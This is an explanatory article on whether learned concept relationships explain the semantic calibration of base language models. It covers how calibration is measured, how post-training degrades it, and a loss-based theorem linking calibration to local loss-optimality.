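# Do concept relationships in language explain calibrated uncertainty in base language models?

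## The question and the ideas it rests on

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During this training, called pretraining, a program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over billions of tokens. To produce text, a computer draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

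Developers usually add a second phase, in which they train the model to follow instructions or to earn reward. This produces a post-trained model, the kind most chatbot users have used. The puzzle concerns base models. On many sets of questions, the share of a base model's sampled answers that agree in meaning is close to how often that shared answer is right. The loss has no term for questions, meaning or truth, so this match needs explaining. One candidate explanation is that the statistics of text reflect relationships among concepts, that the model learns these relationships during pretraining, and that they keep its confidence in line with its accuracy.

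### Confidence in a token, a string and an answer

Calibration is agreement between probability and frequency. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer. If it is calibrated, about 70 of the answers are right; if only 50 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of the whole set of questions, so we can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it always has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

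Suppose two models each answer 200 questions. The first is 70% confident on every question and gets 140 right. The second is 90% confident on half the questions and gets 90 of those right, and is 50% confident on the other half and gets 50 of those right. Both models are calibrated and both get 140 right, but only the second model's confidence separates the questions it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. This separation is called resolution. A model with no resolution could be calibrated just by matching its confidence to the average difficulty of the question set, without understanding any of the questions.

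With free-form answers it is less obvious where to find the confidence at all. Asked "What is the capital of France?", a model may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", to use the example that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The network supplies a probability for each string, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

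p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the question and y is an answer of T tokens. In an invented example, the three strings naming Paris have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, and strings naming other cities share the remaining 0.15. The most likely string has a probability of 0.40, but the model gives Paris a total of 0.85. A model that spread the same 0.85 over more phrasings of Paris would give its top string a lower probability.

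The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over strings. Nakkiran and colleagues use a grouping function, B, which sorts strings into answer classes, each class holding all the strings that give the same answer:

P(class k | x) = the sum of p(z | x) over every string z for which B(x, z) = k

The largest of these sums is the model's semantic confidence. Researchers can't list every possible string, so they estimate this confidence by sampling many answers, sorting them with B and counting how many fall in each group. Semantic calibration is the calibration of this confidence over a set of questions. In practice B is often another language model. The knowledge that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer comes from B, so a good calibration score does not by itself show that the base model has that knowledge too.

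Earlier work avoided the problem of paraphrase by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where a single letter is the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on such questions. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The researchers would not have expected good calibration without visible options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one answer between them. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

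Three years later, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested free-form answers and found that base models were well calibrated on four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still describe open-ended text as the area that needs research, because neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition there.

### Three claims inside the question

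The proposal that concept relationships explain calibration combines three claims, one about text, one about training and one about confidence. People can easily take evidence for one claim as support for the whole proposal.

One claim is that text carries relationships among concepts. This claim holds if a procedure given only token statistics (the counts and conditional frequencies of tokens in the text) can recover relationships that people recognise, such as which city belongs to which country, including some that no single sentence states. The procedure doesn't have to involve a language model.

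Linguists held a version of this view long before language models existed. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the sum of the environments it occurs in. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost all the same sentences, whereas "lawyer" shares only some of them, and Harris held that the more two words differ in their environments, the more they tend to differ in meaning. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and noted that "cow" habitually occurs with "milk" in English sentences while "lioness" does not. But Harris denied that the structure of language maps one-to-one onto a structure of meaning, and Firth counted habitual company as only part of a word's meaning, alongside the social situation of its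 use. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, argue that the two theories diverge in many ways and that the habit of citing them together hides this.

Similarity of use does not fully explain calibration. "Paris" and "Lyon" appear in many of the same contexts, so similarity can lead a model to the right kind of answer but not necessarily to the right answer. Connecting France to its capital requires more specific information, and neither Harris nor Firth was concerned with how confident anyone should be in that connection. Word co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other compared with what their separate frequencies predict, provides some of that information.

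The claim about training is that next-token prediction is enough for a model to absorb these relationships. "Enough" would mean that prediction alone, without labels, images or reward, gives the model internal states that reflect the relationships, and that the model uses those states when it answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this might happen. Training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways and many languages, and linking these descriptions to one internal state lets the model use what it learned from one description to improve its predictions for the others.

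A toy case suggests that learning to predict can take a network beyond memorizing sequences. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network only on transcripts of the board game Othello. They withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, then tested the network on ordinary games, and 99.98% of its moves were legal. A table of memorized games could not have done that. However, Othello has exact rules, so the result is far from showing that a network can learn the looser relationships in ordinary text the same way.

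The claim about confidence is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy because the model has absorbed the relationships. If so, with the same loss and word frequencies, a model that has the concept structure would be calibrated and a model that lacks it would not. This claim could be false even if the other two are true. An n-gram model, for example, only counts how often each short sequence of words occurs. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" 60% of the time in its training text, it predicts "dog" with probability 0.6, and on new text of the same kind it will be right about that often. It is calibrated on the next word, even though it contains nothing anyone would call a concept of a dog.

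Having concepts also does not seem to be enough for calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models are miscalibrated, typically overconfident, and post-training is unlikely to have removed a concept such as Paris. So at most, concepts explain calibration in combination with the pretraining loss. The same researchers proved that calibration is equivalent to a certain kind of optimality in the loss for any function that sorts answers into classes, even by their first letter, so that step does not depend on concepts. But the full argument also requires that the model can easily predict, before its first token, how its own answers will divide among the classes. Concepts may matter here, because a concept-like internal state would be one way to make that prediction.

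### Concept representation and surface correlation

Two definitions make the rival explanations testable. A concept representation is an internal state of the model that stays stable when the same meaning is worded differently, predicts the model's behaviour beyond what word counts predict, and changes the model's answers when an experimenter alters it. A surface correlation links wording or frequency to the right answer in the training text but does not depend on meaning.

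A surface correlation can produce correct answers to some questions. For example, a model could guess a country's capital by naming the city that appears most often near the country's name. This rule gives Paris for France, but it would probably give Sydney for Australia. Confidence can rest on a similar rule. If a model is confident whenever a question uses common words, and questions about common things are easier, its confidence will rise and fall with its accuracy even though it depends only on how familiar the wording is. Kadavath and colleagues saw a related difficulty when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Such a model might learn how hard questions are in general rather than whether it can answer them itself. They compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success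 than the other's. This is evidence that general difficulty doesn't fully explain the predictions, but because the advantage was modest, it could still explain much of them.

One of the three criteria is stability across wordings. Researchers at Anthropic found an example in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) of the post-trained model Claude 3 Sonnet. They identified a pattern that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under varied descriptions, in several languages and in images. Beckmann and Queloz stress that this sensitivity was not sufficient, because a pattern for bridges or for famous landmarks would also have responded this way. The researchers also had to show specificity, and they found that the pattern reached its strongest activations only when this bridge was present.

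Prediction beyond counts is a matter of what remains once the cheap information has gone. Yetman expresses the information that an internal state R carries about a feature Z as mutual information:

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a value, and H(Z | R) is the average surprise that remains once R is known. Requiring only that H(Z) − H(Z | R) be above zero is a weak condition, since almost any two variables correlate. The stricter condition holds the word counts C fixed and requires that H(Z | C) − H(Z | R, C) be above zero. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this kind of comparison. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. Many words' part of speech can be predicted from the word alone, so a probe can score well without using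 anything the network computed from context. The method measures only what the activations add to a baseline such as the word's identity. For calibration, the baseline would have to include frequencies in the training text, which are much harder to obtain than word identity.

A probe that passes this test shows only that it can read the information, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that under some conditions a probe scores above chance on noise that the model is very unlikely to use. It therefore removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model predicts worse. An experimenter can also amplify a state. When the bridge pattern was set to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. However, a network can also behave abnormally because its activations take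 values that they never took in training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore requires that the change in behaviour fit the supposed content of the state and not be explained by disturbance alone.

The definitions describe the two ends of a range. Yetman considers the suggestion that language models retrieve approximate matches, and illustrates it with a translator that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The translator has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*. When it is given the new word "kitty", it matches "ki", "it" and "tt" and outputs *chaton* again. Yetman replies that the stored groups are themselves learned representations of the input. That seems right, but it matters what they represent. "Kitchen" shares "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten", so the same translator could well translate it as *chaton* too. If the groups were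 instead based on the sentences that words appear in, as Harris proposed, "kitten" would be grouped with "young cat" and not with "kitchen". The system would still contain only statistics, but with enough of them it would be hard to say what the group lacks compared with a concept of a kitten.

For this reason, we can seldom answer simply "concept" or "mere statistics". Beckmann and Queloz argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, and that the useful question is which of them produces the model's output on a given task. A model might identify Paris through a rich internal state while its confidence still depends on how common the question's wording is.

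The tests are ordered by what each one assumes. Semantic calibration is measured first, because if the effect came from the choice of B or of the question set, concepts would not be needed to explain it. The two derivations come next, one of calibration from the loss and one of concept structure from word counts. Two tests then check whether surface correlation explains confidence. The first checks whether confidence only tracks frequency in the training text, and the second checks whether it breaks down when the wording changes. Later experiments look for a confidence signal inside the model and alter it. The final experiments train new models on text with controlled statistics, so that the experimenter can vary the relationships in the text itself.

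## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy at the level of meaning

Researchers measure semantic calibration by comparing two numbers for each question. The first is the share of a model's sampled answers that fall in the largest answer class, and the second is 1 if that class is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 such evaluations, each testing one model on one question set in one style of answer. A poor choice of how to prompt the model, how many answers to sample or how to group them can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, or the reverse.

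### From one question to a calibration score

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed it five questions with answers before each test question, and the model continued the pattern by answering. The examples also set the style of the answer, which was a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of reasoning that ended in a final answer. For the sentence style, the researchers varied the structure of the example answers so that the model would word the same answer in different ways. They used the reasoning style only for mathematics.

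They then drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, while a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Lamb (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that adjusting the temperature effectively improves semantic calibration. This helps people who need reliable confidence estimates, but the resulting calibration no longer reflects pretraining alone.

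The grouping function B first extracted an answer from each response, then compared the answers. A script extracted the final answer from one-word responses and reasoning chains. For full sentences, the post-trained model Qwen3-14B-Instruct reduced each response to a core answer, following instructions such as writing numbers as digits and shortening "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". Mathematical answers could then be compared directly. For trivia and other factual questions, the same model was given two answers at a time and output yes or no for whether they agreed.

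Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" 50 times, naming Paris 35 times, Rome 10 times and Berlin 5 times. Its semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.70. Paris is right, so the question scores 1 for accuracy. If the model had named Rome 35 times, its confidence would still have been 0.70, but the question would have scored 0. The 0.70 is an estimate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065, so the model's true probability of naming Paris could easily be 0.64 or 0.76.

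Calibration only appears when many questions are put together. Take 200 questions on which confidence was close to 0.70. If the largest class was right on 136 of them, accuracy was 0.68 and the gap was 0.02. Here is the same calculation for an invented set of 1,000 questions in three groups:

| Average confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
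| 0.40 | 300 | 126 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 136 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to 0.025. This total is the expected calibration error:

ECE = the sum over groups of (questions in the group / all questions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so underconfidence in one group can't cancel overconfidence in another. But sharp boundaries between groups make the score unstable, because a change in confidence from 0.699 to 0.701 can move a question into a different group. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version in which each question also counts towards nearby confidence levels, over a distance of about 0.05. They calculated it on 10,000 random questions from each set, or on the whole set if it was smaller. Smoothing makes the score less precise. Under a bound they cite, a smoothed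 error of 0.02 guarantees only that the model's confidences are, on average, within 0.07 of those of some perfectly calibrated predictor.

Confidence refers to the most common answer among the 50 samples, not to any one sample. Suppose that on each question in a group, 70% of the samples give the most common answer, so confidence is 0.70, and that this answer is right on 70% of the questions. When the most common answer is right, a randomly chosen sample is right 70% of the time, which contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. When it is wrong, at most the remaining 30% of samples can be right, which contributes at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A single sampled answer is therefore right between 49% and 58% of the time, although the model is perfectly calibrated by this definition.

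### Base models that answer at once

The evaluations used four question sets: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

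Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had smoothed calibration errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 in these two styles on OpenMathInstruct-2. Calibration generally differed little between the styles, so the models stayed well calibrated even when they spread their probability over many wordings of one answer.

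Size made little difference either. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and the researchers found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error. A small model can be well calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it often gets wrong, because its confidence is then low where its accuracy is low. One exception was the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which was poorly calibrated on GSM8K when it answered in sentences. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

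This counts somewhat against the proposal that concept relationships explain calibration. Larger models presumably represent those relationships in more detail, so if that detail kept confidence in line with accuracy, calibration should improve with size. The proposal could still be right if even a small model has all the structure required for calibration. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because most training details are not public, but accuracy is at best a rough guide to how detailed a model's concepts are.

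The choice of question set also limits the result. The researchers expected different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model can learn to repeat a widespread false belief in most of its samples, so its confidence will be high on questions that it gets wrong. A test built by keeping the questions that a model fails will also make that model look overconfident, because it leaves out the cases in which the model's confidence was justified. SimpleQA's questions were selected in this way against two OpenAI models, yet the base models from other developers were still well calibrated on it.

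### Base models that reason first

The same base models became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. They were underconfident on both GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's error on OpenMathInstruct-2 rose to about 0.20.

Thinking longer can make a model underconfident because its final answer is chosen by vote. Suppose that a model reasons through a word problem 50 times. In 30 chains it reaches the right total of 72, and in the other 20 it makes arithmetic errors that lead to a dozen different wrong totals. The most common answer is 72, with a confidence of 30/50, or 0.60. If the most common answer is right on 95 of 100 such questions, accuracy is 0.95 and the model is underconfident by 0.35. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K as a weak plurality, meaning that the most common answer is almost always right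 but many of the samples disagree with it. In this invented example, a single sampled answer would be right a little under 60% of the time, so 0.60 is a fair estimate of accuracy for one chain of reasoning but too low for the most common answer.

The models were calibrated on the same question sets when they answered immediately, so mathematics as a subject did not cause the poor calibration. A model has the same weights in both conditions, and so whatever concepts it has are the same too, which is further evidence that having concepts is not enough for calibration. The researchers' explanation is that a model can't easily predict how its answers will divide among the classes when they depend on reasoning it has not yet done.

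### How post-training changes calibration

Evidence that post-training harms calibration predates these experiments. In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly worse. OpenAI measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter, so it did not group answers by meaning.

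Nakkiran and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with free-form answers. Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models were overconfident, although with step-by-step reasoning they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The post-trained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had a calibration error of about 0.95 on OpenMathInstruct-2 in the worst of the three answer styles. An overconfident model's error can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so an error that large requires near-total certainty and hardly any right answers. A mismatch between the way the model usually answers and the required format might explain part of the error.

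A comparison within one model family helps identify which kind of training harms calibration. The researchers tested the base model Mistral-7B and two models that other developers had built from it. One was made by supervised fine-tuning, which trained the base model on example conversations with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The other had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. So learning to follow instructions need not harm calibration, and the change of training objective is the more likely cause of the miscalibration, although this comparison covers only one model family.

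In the abstract of the November 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). In the ICLR 2026 version, they write of "instruction-tuning procedures" instead. The new wording fits DPO better, since DPO trains on a fixed set of preferences and doesn't need a reinforcement-learning loop. But it also seems to cover supervised fine-tuning, which did much less harm in the Mistral comparison.

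Two later studies differ on how general the effect is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the layout that marks the user's text and the assistant's. Averaged over the six pairs, calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it. Tuning increased the error in all six pairs, although it also made the models more accurate.

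*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) evaluated 41 models on sorting short user requests into categories such as setting an alarm. Of eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version was worse calibrated in five and better calibrated in three. Some of the improvements were large. Tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.173 to 0.066 and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.220 to 0.085.

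The studies used the word "confidence" for different quantities:

| Study | Questions | What counts as confidence | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Free-form mathematics and factual questions | Share of 50 samples in the largest answer class | Often overconfident |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Multiple choice with four options | Probability of each option's letter | Worse in six of six pairs |
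| Ganesh and colleagues | 500 requests, 60 possible categories | Probability of one generated string | Worse in five of eight pairs, better in three |

Both 2026 studies include Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning raised the model's calibration error from 0.07 to 0.17 with the chat template, while Ganesh and colleagues found that tuning lowered it from 0.40 to 0.33. The results differ even for the base model, before any tuning.

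The string measure is the weakest of the three for judging calibration on meanings. Ganesh and colleagues took the answer produced by always choosing the most likely token and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers that total, so a long category name gets less confidence than a short one that the model treats as equally suitable. The total would also fall if a base model that received no examples kept writing after the category name, even though this is unrelated to what the model knows. The researchers acknowledge the length problem. They restricted the analysis to a set with short category names because the models more often gave invalid categories on the other sets. Their result shows that on at least one measure, tuned models are not worse calibrated. It is weak evidence about semantic calibration, which they did not measure.

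Multiple-choice letters avoid the length problem, but the model sees the options and never has to produce an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also scored the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one. When they instead asked the models to state their confidence in each option as a percentage, the tuned models were again worse than the base models, but the base models also did badly, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52. A base model can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities and still be unable to report them in words.

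The same researchers found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when the prompt attributed it to the assistant than when it attributed the same answer to the user. The average difference was 0.16 when they measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". At least part of these models' confidence therefore depends on who appears to have given the answer.

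### The effect of too few samples

The share of the largest class overestimates the model's confidence on average, even if sampling and grouping are perfect. For example, if a model is exactly divided between two answers, its true confidence is 0.50. With two samples, both give the same answer half the time, for a top share of 1, and they differ half the time, for a top share of 0.50. The average is therefore 0.75. It falls to 0.62 with 10 samples and is still 0.56 with 50. This bias arises because the same samples determine which class is largest and measure its share, and the largest class is usually one that was sampled more often than its true probability by chance. When one answer is far more likely than the others, chance rarely determines which class is largest, and the bias almost disappears.

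*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) analyses this bias and tests a remedy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues divide the samples into two halves, choose the most common answer in one half and measure its share in the other. On the evenly divided question this gives 0.50 on average. But when one answer is slightly more likely than the other, the less likely one is sometimes the most common in the first half, which makes the measured share too low on average. Both estimates approach the true value as the number of samples grows, the original from above and the split-sample estimate from below.

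How much this matters depends on how close the two leading answers are:

m = Δ / √(p / n)

Here Δ is the difference between their probabilities, p is the sum of their probabilities and n is the number of samples used to choose the winner. For an overconfident model, the split-sample method estimates the calibration error more accurately than the ordinary method when m is below about 0.61. With 50 samples and probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, m is 0.41 and the split-sample method helps. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, m is 0.79 and the method overcorrects, giving an estimate that is lower than the ordinary one but further from the true error. Researchers therefore can't choose between the two methods by picking the lower estimate.

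Wang and colleagues applied both methods to five commercial models on SimpleQA, on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The split-sample error was lower in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.006 and 0.020. This is a small correction compared with the models' overall errors, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an average confidence of 0.84 on SimpleQA but got only 48% of the questions right, and switching estimators would not remove that overconfidence. The study did not include base versions of these models, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

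The same correction could matter more for base models, since their reported errors are often only 0.02 or 0.03. The bias raises measured confidence, so it could hide slight underconfidence on questions where the leading answers are close, but it would not make an overconfident model look calibrated. Repeating the base-model evaluations with split samples would show whether the bias matters here and require no new training.

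### Errors in grouping the answers

A judge that is too strict puts answers with the same meaning in different classes. If it separated 15 answers of "Paris, France" from 20 of "Paris", confidence in the earlier example would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, even though the answer would still be correct. Over many questions, the model would look underconfident.

The effect of a lenient judge is harder to notice. Suppose it treats 1912 and 1913 as the same answer. The largest class grows and confidence rises, but the judge also accepts 1913 when the reference answer is 1912, so accuracy rises too and the calibration score may hardly change. A judge that put every possible answer into one class would give a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 1 on every question, making any model perfectly calibrated. Pairwise judgements can also contradict each other. If a judge matches A with B and B with C but not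 A with C, the classes depend on the order in which a program makes the comparisons.

The meaning of a low calibration error therefore depends on how well the answers were grouped into classes. Someone checking a result should read a sample of the groups, repeat the scoring with another judge and see whether accuracy changes as well as calibration. It also helps to use a judge that isn't one of the models being tested. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to group the answers of five models, including GPT-5.4 itself.

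The prompt can cause errors that look like poor calibration. Some models, especially Qwen models, began to reason when the examples called for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues excluded math responses in the one-word condition that ran to more than 15 characters before the first line break, because reasoned answers belong to a different condition. Without such a filter, the underconfidence of reasoned answers would distort the results for immediate answers. But filtering also changes which samples count, and a model that reasons mainly on hard questions would lose more of its samples on those questions.

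Long answers raise a problem that better grouping alone can't solve. Even the reasoning chains in these experiments ended in one number or expression that a script could extract. An answer to "What caused the First World War?" may contain ten claims, and each of 50 samples may contain a different set. In that case, if B requires complete agreement, the largest class has one member and confidence is 0.02. If B compares only the main cause, confidence may be high even though the rest of each answer is wrong. A third option is to measure agreement on each claim separately, but this tests calibration on claims instead of questions. The good results for base models come from questions with one short reference answer, and there is no automatic way to extend them to essays or explanations.

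B groups the answers, so even faultless grouping would not show that the base model itself groups them by meaning. If a model gave every string the right probability of being the answer that follows the question, the total for any group of strings would also be right, whether the group contained all the ways of naming Paris or all the strings with an even number of letters. Real models don't predict whole strings that accurately, but to be calibrated on answer classes, they only need their errors on individual strings to balance out within the leading class, across questions with the same confidence. Sampling can show that these errors balance out, but not what in the training causes this.

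## Why a loss on tokens can produce calibration on meanings

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, yet it ends up calibrated on whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the loss, without assuming anything about concepts. A model that is overconfident in its answers could lower its loss by becoming less confident, and training should already have made any such improvement that the network can easily learn. They proved part of this argument and assumed the rest.

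### From the loss on tokens to the loss on answers

A hypothetical model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Its first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "It's" with probability 0.40 and "Sydney" with probability 0.20. (For simplicity, "It's" counts as one token.) After "It's", the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.75 and "Sydney" with probability 0.25. The string "It's Canberra" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.75, or 0.30.

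If the training text answers with "It's Canberra", the loss is 0.916 on the first token and 0.288 on the second. The sum is 1.204, which is minus the logarithm of 0.30 and so is also the loss on the whole string. The two always agree, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

−log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Reducing the total loss on tokens therefore reduces the total loss on answers by the same amount. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use the same identity for whole documents and show that the average loss on a document is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. Training can't change the entropy of the text, so it can only reduce the loss by reducing this divergence.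 The divergence never reaches zero in real models, so we need to know which kinds of error training removes.

It helps to split the loss a second way. The model gives the Canberra class a total of 0.70, and "It's Canberra" makes up 0.30/0.70, or 43%, of that. The loss of 1.204 is the sum of 0.357 for the class (minus the logarithm of 0.70) and 0.847 for the wording (minus the logarithm of 0.43). The same split works for any grouping function B:

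−log p(y | x) = −log P(class of y | x) − log p(y | x, class of y)

The first term on the right contains the class probabilities that semantic calibration concerns. The loss contains such a term for every possible grouping of strings, including groupings that no person would find meaningful, so it has one for meaning even though nobody deliberately added it.

### Lowering confidence by tilting

Nakkiran and colleagues consider one simple way of changing a model's answers. They multiply the probability of every string in the most likely answer class by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The class becomes more likely if τ is positive and less likely if τ is negative. The wordings within the class keep their relative proportions, so a tilt changes only the class part of the loss.

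The size of the tilt can depend on the model's semantic confidence, but not on anything else about the question. For example, a rule might set τ = −0.44 whenever confidence is 0.70 and change nothing otherwise.

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.70 on a large set of questions, but its most likely class is right on only 60% of them. A tilt of −0.44 multiplies the class by e^−0.44, or 0.643. This reduces its probability from 0.70 to 0.45, while the other classes still have 0.30 between them. The new total is 0.75, and dividing by it gives 0.60 for the most likely class and 0.40 for the rest. The factor of 0.643 comes from dividing the odds that the model should have by the odds that it has:

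e^τ = (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.70 / 0.30) = 0.643

On 60 of every 100 questions, the most likely class is right, and the tilt reduces the probability of the correct string by a factor of 0.60/0.70. This adds 0.154 nats to the loss (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On the other 40 questions, the correct string is in another class, and its probability rises by a factor of 0.40/0.30, which removes 0.288 nats. The average saving is

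0.40 × 0.288 − 0.60 × 0.154 = 0.023 nats per question

The tilt increases the model's loss on the Australian question, because Canberra was the right answer. But it lowers the average loss, because it applies to every question the model answers with this confidence, and the model gets those questions wrong more often than that confidence implies.

### Why calibration means that no tilt helps

A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of changes if no change in the family lowers its average loss. Such a model could still answer very few questions about capital cities correctly.

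The main theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping B if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for tilts of B's most likely class. This is true for every model, grouping and distribution of questions and answers.

To see why, take all the questions on which the model has confidence v, and let a be its accuracy on them. A tilt of t changes the average loss on these questions by

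ln(1 + (e^t − 1) × v) − a × t

The slope of this expression, as t changes, is the confidence after the tilt minus the accuracy. In the example, the slope starts at 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Because it is positive, a negative tilt lowers the loss, which keeps falling until confidence reaches 0.60. If confidence equals accuracy from the start, the slope starts at zero, and no tilt of any size lowers the loss because the curve bends upwards everywhere. A tilt can therefore lower a model's loss if and only if the model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence.

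Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the researchers also proved an approximate version, which guarantees a saving at least proportional to the square of the calibration error. For small errors, that guaranteed saving can be very small. If accuracy in the example were 0.68 instead of 0.60, the best tilt would save only about 0.001 nats per question, less than a twentieth of the saving at 0.60. Calibration errors of 0.02 or 0.03, which are typical of base models that answer immediately, might remain because removing them lowers the loss so little.

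The theorem gives a condition equivalent to calibration, but it doesn't show that training will produce calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that a pretrained model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. If a small amount of fine-tuning could teach the model a family of tilts, then no tilt in that family should lower its pretraining loss. This assumption is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one. A proof by Błasiok and colleagues gives it some support. They show that if small networks can represent a set of changes, those changes can't much improve the lowest-loss network in a family of slightly larger networks. However, developers train models through many small adjustments, which aren't guaranteed to find the lowest-loss network.

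The assumption has to be about loss on new text, not only on the model's training text. Image classifiers show why. Developers usually train them with cross-entropy loss too, but some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Developers of image classifiers want few errors and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, while developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. This explanation fits what we know about both kinds of model, but they did not test it, for example by training a language model for too long.

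The assumption also can't be true for every family of changes. A stricter kind of calibration would require all the class probabilities to be right, including Sydney's and Melbourne's shares of the remaining 0.30. The tilts for this would depend on the whole list of probabilities, and there are too many possible lists for a model to learn the right tilt for each. The researchers therefore predict only that confidence in the most likely answer will be calibrated.

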